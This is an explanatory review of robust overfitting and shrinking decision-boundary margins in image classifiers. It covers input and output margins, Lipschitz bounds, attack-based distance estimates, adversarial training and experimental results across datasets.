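# Robust overfitting and shrinking margins during neural network training: evidence and explanations

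## Margins, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Robust overfitting and shrinking margins are two effects that researchers have observed in neural network classifiers as training continues. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Both effects concern how small a change to the input can change the network's answer. In many highly accurate networks, a change too small for a person to see is enough. Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such altered inputs in 2013 and 2014, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Szegedy's group named them adversarial examples.

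More training usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it does not necessarily make it more robust, meaning harder to fool. Researchers measure robustness in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### The decision boundary and its margins

A classifier with c classes computes scores f₁(x), …, f_c(x) for an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so moving an input across it changes the predicted class. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition to study how the boundary moves during training.

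The input margin of x, also called its robust radius, is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the prediction at x + δ differs from the prediction at x

The input margin of an example x is the distance from x to the decision boundary. This distance is meaningful only with a stated norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file.

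The output margin of an example x with correct class y is a difference between scores:

m(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

The logit margin is positive when the network's prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Computing it takes a single evaluation of the network, and the usual training losses fall as the margin grows.

For a linear classifier one can compute both margins exactly. Take two classes and let w·x be the difference between their scores, so that the prediction depends only on the sign of w·x. A change δ that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·(x + δ) = 0, that is, w·δ = −w·x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so no δ shorter than |w·x|/‖w‖ can reach the boundary. The change δ = −(w·x/‖w‖²)w, which runs perpendicular to the boundary, has exactly that length. Hence

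d(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖

Suppose w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), with x in the positive class. Then w·x = 10 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the output margin is 10 and the distance to the boundary is 2. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). Doubling the weights to (6, 8) raises the output margin to 20 and the norm to 10, but the distance is still 2 because the boundary has not moved. The logistic loss on this example, log(1 + e^(−m)), still drops from about 0.00005 to about 0.000000002. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights without moving the boundary, so an increase in the output margin is not evidence that the distance has increased.

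The normalised margin removes this effect of scale. It applies to homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by cᵏ when all the weights are multiplied by c. A three-layer network without offset terms, built from the common ReLU unit (which outputs max(0, z) for an input z), has k = 3: doubling every weight multiplies its scores by eight. With θ for the full set of weights, the normalised margin is

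γ(θ) = [min over training examples i of m(xᵢ, yᵢ)] / ‖θ‖ᵏ

In the linear case, k = 1, and if the classifier gets every training example right, this is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In a deep network it is not a distance, because the size of the weights does not determine how steeply the scores change around a given input.

Each example has its own input margin, so summarising a set of examples requires choosing a statistic. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish the minimum margin from the average margin. Their minimum counts a misclassified example's distance from the decision boundary as negative, so it is positive only when every prediction is right. Their average uses unsigned distances for all examples, whether or not they are classified correctly. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if the distances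 of three correctly classified examples change from 1, 5 and 6 to 2, 3 and 4, the minimum doubles while the average falls from 4 to 3. Much of the disagreement over how margin maximisation affects robustness arises because some results concern the minimum and others the average.

The distance to the decision boundary also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the distance to a linear boundary in three norms. In ℓ∞ the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, and in ℓ₁, which adds up the changes to all coordinates, it is the largest absolute weight. The point above lies at distance 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ₁. For any one linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same factor. This need not hold for curved boundaries. The paper gives an example of points around a parabola that all have ℓ₂ distance 1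 but have different ℓ∞ distances.

### From scores to distances

Output margins are cheap and input margins are what matters for robustness, so a link between them would be useful. The Lipschitz constant provides one. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the resulting bound for the ℓ₂ norm. If the input moves by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The output margin suffers most when the correct score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. For a correctly classified example this gives

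d(x) ≥ m(x, y) / (√2·L)

The bound can be very loose. L describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space, in any direction, and the network's output may change much more slowly near a particular example. Nobody knows the exact L of a large network either, so it is often replaced by an easily computed estimate. This estimate multiplies the constants of the separate layers, as if every layer stretched its input as much as possible in the same direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the resulting gap in an ordinarily trained network. The median radius they could guarantee was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by an attack was 0.97, about eighty times larger. They attributed a factor of roughly 40 to the overestimate of L and only about 2 to everything else. When they trained a network to keep L small and output margins large, the median gap shrank to a factor of 1.72.

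An input can also have a large output margin and still be very close to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plot the output margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. In a standard 56-layer network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.07. In a second network, built to have Lipschitz constant 1, the margin guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

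In adversarially trained networks, output margins and input margins tend to rank examples similarly. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the gap between the two highest scores with estimated input margins on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The rank correlation was strong in most of the models, reaching 0.86, but weak in two that were trained with methods designed to enlarge margins. Because the comparison is between examples within one finished network, it doesn't show that input margins grow when output margins grow during training.

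### Bounding a distance that is too hard to compute

The linear formula has no practical counterpart for deep networks. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) reports that the Reluplex solver, which discards many combinations early, can still take several hours to find the exact distance for one example in a network with 300 units. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness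 for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest ℓ₁ perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

Researchers therefore trap the distance between two bounds. An attack supplies the upper one: any perturbation that flips the prediction proves that the boundary is at least that near. Most of the studies that track distances during training rely on attacks, and a common choice is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in a paper of that name. DeepFool applies the linear formula over and over. At the current point it replaces the score difference g by its tangent, whose slope is the gradient ∇g, and moves to the place where the tangent is zero:

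x_new = x − g(x)·∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

A classifier on the plane with score difference g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 has the circle of radius 1 as its boundary, and the point (2, 0) lies at distance 1 from it. At that point g = 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step has length 3/4 and ends at (1.25, 0). This is still outside the circle because the step uses a linear approximation of g. The second step ends at (1.025, 0) and the third at about (1.0003, 0). The iterates approach the circle but don't cross it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In this example, that moves the point across the circle and gives an estimate of about 1.02 for a true distance of 1. With more than two classes, the method computes the linearised distance to every rival class at each step and moves toward the nearest.

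DeepFool is a greedy method and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. Still, on several networks its average perturbation was about a fifth the size of that found by the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The same network can thus appear five times more robust under a weak attack. An attack can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary but cannot underestimate it. If measured distances fall during training, the true distances at the end are therefore no larger than measured, but those at the start may be overestimated if the attack worked less well on the early network.

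A certificate gives the lower bound, a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction. The Lipschitz inequality gives one kind, and Weng and colleagues compute another by bounding the behavior of each ReLU unit. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. Certificates also depend on accurate estimates. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a standard way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early therefore makes L too small and the claimed radius too large.

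### Adversarial training

Standard training minimises the loss on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed versions of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast it as a min-max problem, which for a finite training set reads

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

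where ℓ is the loss and ε the permitted radius. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, carried out separately for each example. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results of that attack. If the prediction is correct throughout the ball of radius ε around an example, then the input margin of that example exceeds ε.

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the ball and takes repeated steps that raise the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm one step is

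δ_new = clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size and ∇ₓℓ the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed input. Let ε be 8/255 and α be 2/255. A pixel that the attack has already shifted by 7/255, and whose gradient is positive, moves to 9/255, and the clipping brings it back to 8/255. After a set number of such steps, the training algorithm updates the weights using the loss at the perturbed input.

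PGD is a search, so it may miss the worst perturbation, in which case adversarial training minimises a loss smaller than the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues argued that the gap is small in practice. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. Better maxima may still exist, but a gradient-based search seems unlikely to find them.

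### Robust accuracy and the distribution of margins

Robust error is the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong under attack within a stated radius, and robust accuracy is the remainder. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measure robust error with PGD, usually using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Public rankings use a stronger test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. The model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the best result since then is 74%, achieved using 300 million generated images as training data.

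These percentages and the distances above are two views of the same thing. An example survives every perturbation of size r or less exactly when the classifier gets it right to begin with and no change of that size alters the prediction. So

robust accuracy at r = share of examples with a correct prediction and d(x) > r

Plotting this share against r gives a robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as r grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a quick way to draw it by finding a minimal perturbation for each example, sorting the examples by perturbation size and sweeping a threshold across them. Ngnawé and colleagues checked that estimated margins agree with AutoAttack results. Across their models, the share of correctly classified test images with an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from the AutoAttack figure by an average of 1.3 percentage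 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

Robust accuracy at a single radius is only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against radius. For example, four correctly classified examples might have distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 under one network and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 under another. The average margin is 1 in both cases. At r = 0.5 the robust accuracies are 100% and 25%, but at r = 2 they are 0% and 25%, so the ranking reverses. Rankings of real models also change with the radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the ℓ₂ radius for published CIFAR-10 defences, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. The area under the curve is less arbitrary, since it equals the average distance with misclassified examples counted as zero. Wu and Yu's average margin differs slightly from this area because it includes the full distance for misclassified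 examples.

The choice of measure depends partly on how the network was trained. After standard training, almost every image lies within 8/255 of the boundary, so robust accuracy at that radius is near zero and can't show whether images move even closer. Studies of standard training therefore report distances, whereas studies of adversarial training mostly report robust error at one radius. A network's average distance can rise while its robust accuracy at a given radius falls, so neither measure can be inferred from the other.

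### Two observations to explain

A modern network has enough weights to fit its training data in many ways, and the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Gradient descent has a known bias towards large margins, so one would expect the decision boundary to move away from the data as training continues.

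Two observations seem to conflict with that expectation. Both Mickisch and colleagues and Wu and Yu found that the average distance from examples to the decision boundary falls during standard training, even late in training when accuracy is already high. Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, robust test error reaches a minimum and then rises, from 43.2% to 51.4% in their main CIFAR-10 run, while robust training error keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. The two effects differ in that robust overfitting widens the gap between training and test performance, whereas Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to both training and test images.

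## Learning curves of adversarially trained networks

A learning curve plots a network's error against the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data. For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Rice and colleagues plotted standard and robust error on the training and test images. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image network with widened layers, for 200 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

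Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. Robust test error, measured on images under attack, reached its low of 43.2% just after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, standard test error, measured on unmodified images, fell slightly from 13.9% to 13.4%.

### Other datasets and norms

Rice and colleagues found the same rise on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the mean over the last five epochs, with the standard deviation across those epochs. The last column gives standard test error at the best checkpoint and at the end.

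| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) | Standard error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
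| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows need more caution than the others. These runs continued training robust models released by another group instead of starting from scratch. The ℓ∞ model's robust error began at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% at one checkpoint and then rose, with large swings from epoch to epoch. Because "best" is defined as the minimum over many noisy values, it favors epochs where the error was low by chance, which accounts for part of the 22.8-point rise. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the rise is more than two and a half times the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the fluctuations are under half a point and hardly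 matter. The paper gives three different radii for the ImageNet ℓ₂ run (76/255, 128/255 and 3), which makes that row hard to compare with the rest.

### Learning-rate schedules and network width

In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust test error rises soon after the first abrupt drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tested whether the abruptness was responsible by training a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, with four gentler schedules. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, one followed a cosine curve, and a cyclic one raised the rate before lowering it. Robust test error eventually rose with all four, and none produced a checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's best. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of the run, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final error worse.

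Tuning the abrupt learning rate schedule at best slightly improved the smaller network's best robust error, and robust overfitting followed in every case. The best robust error was 46.7% with the usual settings and 46.0% when the learning rate dropped to 0.006 instead of 0.01. Moving the drop to between epochs 60 and 90 gave 46.9% to 47.4%, and starting at a rate of 0.5 gave 51.0%.

On SVHN, the rise began before the learning rate first dropped, after only nine epochs in the ℓ₂ run. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs didn't reach until epoch 100. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than when the rate drops.

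Rice and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets of many widths and found that widening a network and training it for longer have different effects on robust test error, although both let the network fit its training data more closely. In standard training, test error often follows a pattern known as double descent: as networks grow, it falls, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Researchers use this pattern to explain why very large networks do not overfit. The robust test error of the final models also showed double descent, and it kept falling beyond a width factor of 5. But at every width, the final model was clearly less robust than the best checkpoint of the same run. At a width factor of 20, the largest they could run, robust error rose from 41.8% at the best checkpoint to 48.8% at the end of training. Both errors were lower than in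 the main run, which had a width factor of 10.

### Early stopping and the comparison of defences

If robustness peaks partway through training, the obvious remedy is to stop there. Test images should play no part in training, including the choice of when to stop, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. For a PreActResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

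Early stopping changed how researchers compare defences. The leading method at the time was TRADES, from 2019, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement on plain adversarial training, but its code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and 20-step attack, reached 42.3%.

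Under their own slightly stronger attack, the best TRADES checkpoint had an error of 45.0%. This was 6.4 points lower than the error of the final checkpoint of plain adversarial training (51.4%), but 1.8 points higher than that of its best checkpoint (43.2%). Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from the choice of checkpoint.

The comparison does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because other settings also differed. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training and found run lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each update, also varied, from 0.0002 in TRADES to 0.0005 in the work of Rice's group. In their own experiments, Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy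 by more than 7 points, about as much as robust overfitting does. TRADES models retrained with better settings set a new record against AutoAttack. The same experiments showed that networks with a smaller weight decay learn faster but overfit more.

Early stopping became a default in such comparisons, and later papers often report both the best and the last checkpoint. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), for instance, reports both on three datasets and under several attacks, including AutoAttack, and presents the small gap between the two checkpoints as an advantage of its method.

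### Other remedies

Rice and colleagues also tried the remedies normally used for overfitting in standard training. The results below are for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using the best setting they found for each remedy.

| Remedy | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ₁ weight penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
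| ℓ₂ weight penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 |

The weight penalties add a cost for large weights, measured by the sum of their absolute values (ℓ₁) or of their squares (ℓ₂). Weak penalties left robust overfitting in place. Strong ones removed it, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training data well, so that training and test error were both high. (A second table in the paper gives 51.4% as the final error for the ℓ₂ penalty, but only 55.2% fits the stated rise of 8.8 points.)

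Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. With cutout, robust test error still rose slowly, though less with larger squares. With mixup, robust test error was noisy but generally fell throughout training, so mixup countered robust overfitting to some degree. However, its final error was more than two percentage points higher than that of early stopping.

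The semi-supervised runs added 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Their smoothed robust error curve is nearly flat, even though the final error was 6.9 points above the best. Robust error still varied by almost ten points after the training error had settled, and the best checkpoint came at one of the low points, so the gap is not good evidence of severe robust overfitting. Combining the extra data with early stopping was the only approach that clearly beat early stopping alone.

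### Standard training and catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting came as a surprise because standard training rarely behaves this way. Networks often keep improving on test images after reaching zero training error, so people commonly train them for as long as they can. Many practitioners save the best checkpoint, but in standard training it usually comes at the end of the run. On unmodified images alone, most of the adversarial runs on the smaller datasets look similar to standard training. Standard test error fell slightly on SVHN and CIFAR-10 while robust test error rose. But on CIFAR-100 in the ℓ₂ norm and on ImageNet, both errors rose.

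Catastrophic overfitting follows a different course from robust overfitting. It can occur when researchers save time by training against the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead of PGD. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. The network becomes robust to the weak attack it trains on but not to stronger ones.

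A PGD attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting at once, whereas robust overfitting shows only on test images, under the same attack used in training. Rice and colleagues showed that one can occur without the other. In their FGSM runs, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A much shorter run of 50 epochs with a cyclic learning rate ended at 53.2%, before robust overfitting could set in.

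### How the effect depends on the radius

Adversarial training with a radius of zero is standard training, so one would expect robust overfitting to weaken as the radius shrinks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) plots CIFAR-10 learning curves for ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust test accuracy declines slightly at 2/255 and more severely at larger radii.

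The trend appears to reverse beyond 8/255. In a separate comparison by Wei and colleagues, robust test accuracy fell between the best checkpoint and the last by 5.3 points for a radius of 8/255 (47.8% to 42.5%), 4.6 points for 12/255 (38.7% to 34.1%) and 3.2 points for 16/255 (31.3% to 28.1%). They interpret the smaller losses as a weakening of robust overfitting. But the networks with larger radii also had lower best accuracy. As a share of that accuracy, the losses are 11%, 12% and 10%, so the effect is about as strong at 16/255 as at 8/255.

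These accuracies suggest that each network was tested against attacks at its own training radius. If so, curves for different radii are also hard to compare, because a larger radius makes both training and testing harder, and the curves alone don't show how much each affects accuracy.

### Transformers and newer training methods

The early curves came from convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters. Newer experiments include vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate all of them to one another. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was lower at the last checkpoint than at the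 best in all five:

- PreActResNet-18: from 45.8% to 41.7%
- WideResNet-34-10: from 44.1% to 37.2%
- WideResNet-34-20, a wider version: from 41.1% to 39.2%
- ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights: from 31.0% to 26.2%
- ViT-L, a transformer with 303 million weights: from 34.3% to 25.6%

The larger transformer lost the most accuracy and the larger convolutional network the least, so these runs show no simple relationship between size and decline. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet trained against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ attacks fell from 22.2% to 8.4% in ℓ∞ robust accuracy, measured on 2,000 images. With Muon, a newer optimiser, WideResNet-34-20 avoided this decline, with almost the same ℓ∞ accuracy at both checkpoints (46.6% and 46.8%), but both transformers still lost around ten points.

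The curve keeps the same shape under a somewhat stronger test attack. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18 was trained against ten-step PGD and tested against a 20-step attack. The network's robust test accuracy still peaked just after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and then fell.

### The limits of a single curve

A learning curve shows when robustness begins to decline, which a single measurement at the end of training cannot show. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 25.0 points between robust accuracy on training and test images for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with PGD. Without the learning curve, we can't tell whether test robustness fell during training or only levelled off while training robustness kept rising.

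Whether robustness appears to decline after the best checkpoint also depends on the attack used to choose that checkpoint. Yan and colleagues always chose it by ℓ∞ robustness, even for networks trained against other attacks. When they trained WideResNet-34-10 against ℓ₁ attacks, its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 19.4% at the chosen checkpoint to 16.8% at the end of training, which would suggest robust overfitting. Over the same period, its ℓ₁ accuracy rose from 33.3% to 51.0%.

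Even with a fixed norm and radius, a learning curve shows only the net change in accuracy, not how many predictions changed in each direction. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, compared the best and last checkpoints of a ResNet-18 image by image, averaging over ten runs on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack, 10.2% of the test images went from a correct to an incorrect prediction and 3.3% went the other way, for a net loss of 6.9 points.

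The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly without perturbation. Their distance to the decision boundary had therefore shrunk to less than 8/255, but most had not crossed it. Because the curve covers only one radius, a fall in distance from 9/255 to 7/255 looks the same as a fall from 9/255 to 1/255, and a fall from 20/255 to 9/255 does not appear.

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Lee and Chung attribute it to the memorisation of training images that the network cannot learn to classify robustly. Both explanations predict that robust test accuracy peaks and then declines, so the timing of the decline does not reveal its cause. Choosing between them requires experiments that change the training.

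## Measurements that find distances shrinking during standard training

Learning curves at a fixed radius reveal little about standard training, so two groups measured the distances themselves while networks trained.

### An exact case: zeros and ones

Wu and Yu first studied logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the distance from an image to the decision boundary can be computed exactly. They trained it to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A flat boundary can put every training image of these two digits on the correct side. For such linearly separable data, Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent turns the weights towards those of the hard-margin support vector machine, the linear classifier with the largest possible minimum margin.

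The minimum margin rose during training and approached the support-vector value, as the theorem predicts, while the average margin dropped sharply in the early epochs and then kept falling. Both trends continued after the training error reached zero, so the boundary was still moving. Histograms of the distances show most images drifting towards the boundary, because as it turned away from the few nearest images, it moved closer to the rest. Wu and Yu also computed the nearest adversarial example to selected digits at different epochs, and the changes to the digits became harder to see as training went on.

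They argue that overfitting cannot explain the decline, because the average margin fell on both training and test images while the classifier got no worse at classifying either. Their main text says that test accuracy "continues to decrease" during training, which would be a sign of overfitting. They almost certainly meant "error", since their appendix plots the curves and reports that neither training error nor test error ever rises, and the argument works with that correction.

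### Estimates for deeper networks

Wu and Yu then trained six models, three on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10: a linear classifier for all ten classes, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and a small convolutional network. The linear models trained for 1,000 epochs and the others for 200. For the networks they estimated distances on 500 random images at ten points during training, using

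d(x) ≈ min over k ≠ ŷ of [f_ŷ(x) − f_k(x)] / L_k

where ŷ is the predicted class and L_k measures how steeply the score difference changes around x. They took L_k to be the largest gradient norm among 51,200 random points within an ℓ₂ distance of 5.

In all three CIFAR-10 models, the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell, and the average kept falling after training and test error had levelled off. Two of the three MNIST models followed the same pattern. In the third, a convolutional network, the average stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Wu and Yu suspect that their estimate was too inaccurate to detect such small changes. Test error did not rise in any of the six models.

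With the true maximum slope, the formula would give a guaranteed lower bound on the distance, but random sampling can miss the steepest point and so make the distance look too large. The estimate can also be too small, because it depends on slopes far beyond the boundary. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so if the samples are spread evenly, most of them lie nearly 5 from the image, about thirty times the average margin of 0.17 for the one-hidden-layer CIFAR-10 network. If the slopes at that distance steepened during training, the estimated average could fall even though the boundary did not move.

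The margin estimate for the MNIST convolutional network also seems inconsistent with its robust accuracy. After standard training, the network kept 87.5% robust accuracy against a 1,000-step PGD attack with an ℓ₂ radius of 2. If 87.5% of the images were more than 2 away from the boundary, the average margin would be at least 1.75, but the estimate was 1.01. Either the estimate was far too low or PGD missed many adversarial examples. The second explanation is plausible because LeNet, another small convolutional network, kept only 22.6% at the same radius.

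### Training for a larger average margin

If standard training sacrifices the average margin, one can add that average to the objective. Wu and Yu minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − λ · (1/n) Σ over correctly classified i of min(τ, d(xᵢ))

where λ sets the weight of the margin term. The cap τ prevents a few very distant examples from dominating it. In a deep network d(x) is too expensive to compute, so they use a margin measured in the last hidden layer, where the classifier is linear. They also penalise ‖WWᵀ − I‖² for each weight matrix W, which pushes the layer's Lipschitz constant towards 1. With the Lipschitz constants under control, an example far from the boundary in the last hidden layer must also be far from it in the input space.

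The table gives results for the two one-hidden-layer networks. The smaller and larger ℓ₂ radii are 1 and 2 for MNIST, and 0.2 and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, smaller radius (%) | Robust accuracy, larger radius (%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.2 | 49.2 | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | Lipschitz penalty only | 96.0 | 80.6 | 34.1 | 1.36 |
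| MNIST | Penalty and margin term | 96.0 | 81.0 | 38.4 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 54.0 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz penalty only | 50.1 | 41.7 | 32.6 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty and margin term | 50.4 | 42.8 | 35.7 | 0.54 |

With the full regulariser, the average margin no longer collapsed during training, but standard accuracy was two to four points lower. Wu and Yu conclude that training must maximise the average margin explicitly. But in these two networks, the Lipschitz penalty alone achieved about nine-tenths of the gain on MNIST and three-quarters on CIFAR-10. The margin term helped mainly at the larger radii.

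The regulariser also gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training in a test on CIFAR-10. A five-layer convolutional network had 28.9% robust accuracy at radius 0.4 after standard training, 47.0% after adversarial training and 50.0% after training with the regulariser, which takes about as long as standard training. A slower defence called Deep Defense reached 56.4%.

### Distances at every epoch

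Mickisch and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks and used DeepFool after every epoch to estimate distances to the decision boundary, in both the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At each epoch they averaged the distances of 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images.

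Before training, the images lay very close to the decision boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. It kept declining when Mickisch and colleagues trained for longer. On MNIST, a fully connected network reached almost zero error within a few epochs, and its average distance still fell slightly after the first epoch. They found no significant difference between the training and test averages.

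Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one, and their distances kept shrinking. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss, which penalises mistakes heavily, moves the boundary towards these images until it passes them. An image that the boundary has just passed is classified correctly but is still very close to it, so it lowers the average distance for correctly classified images.

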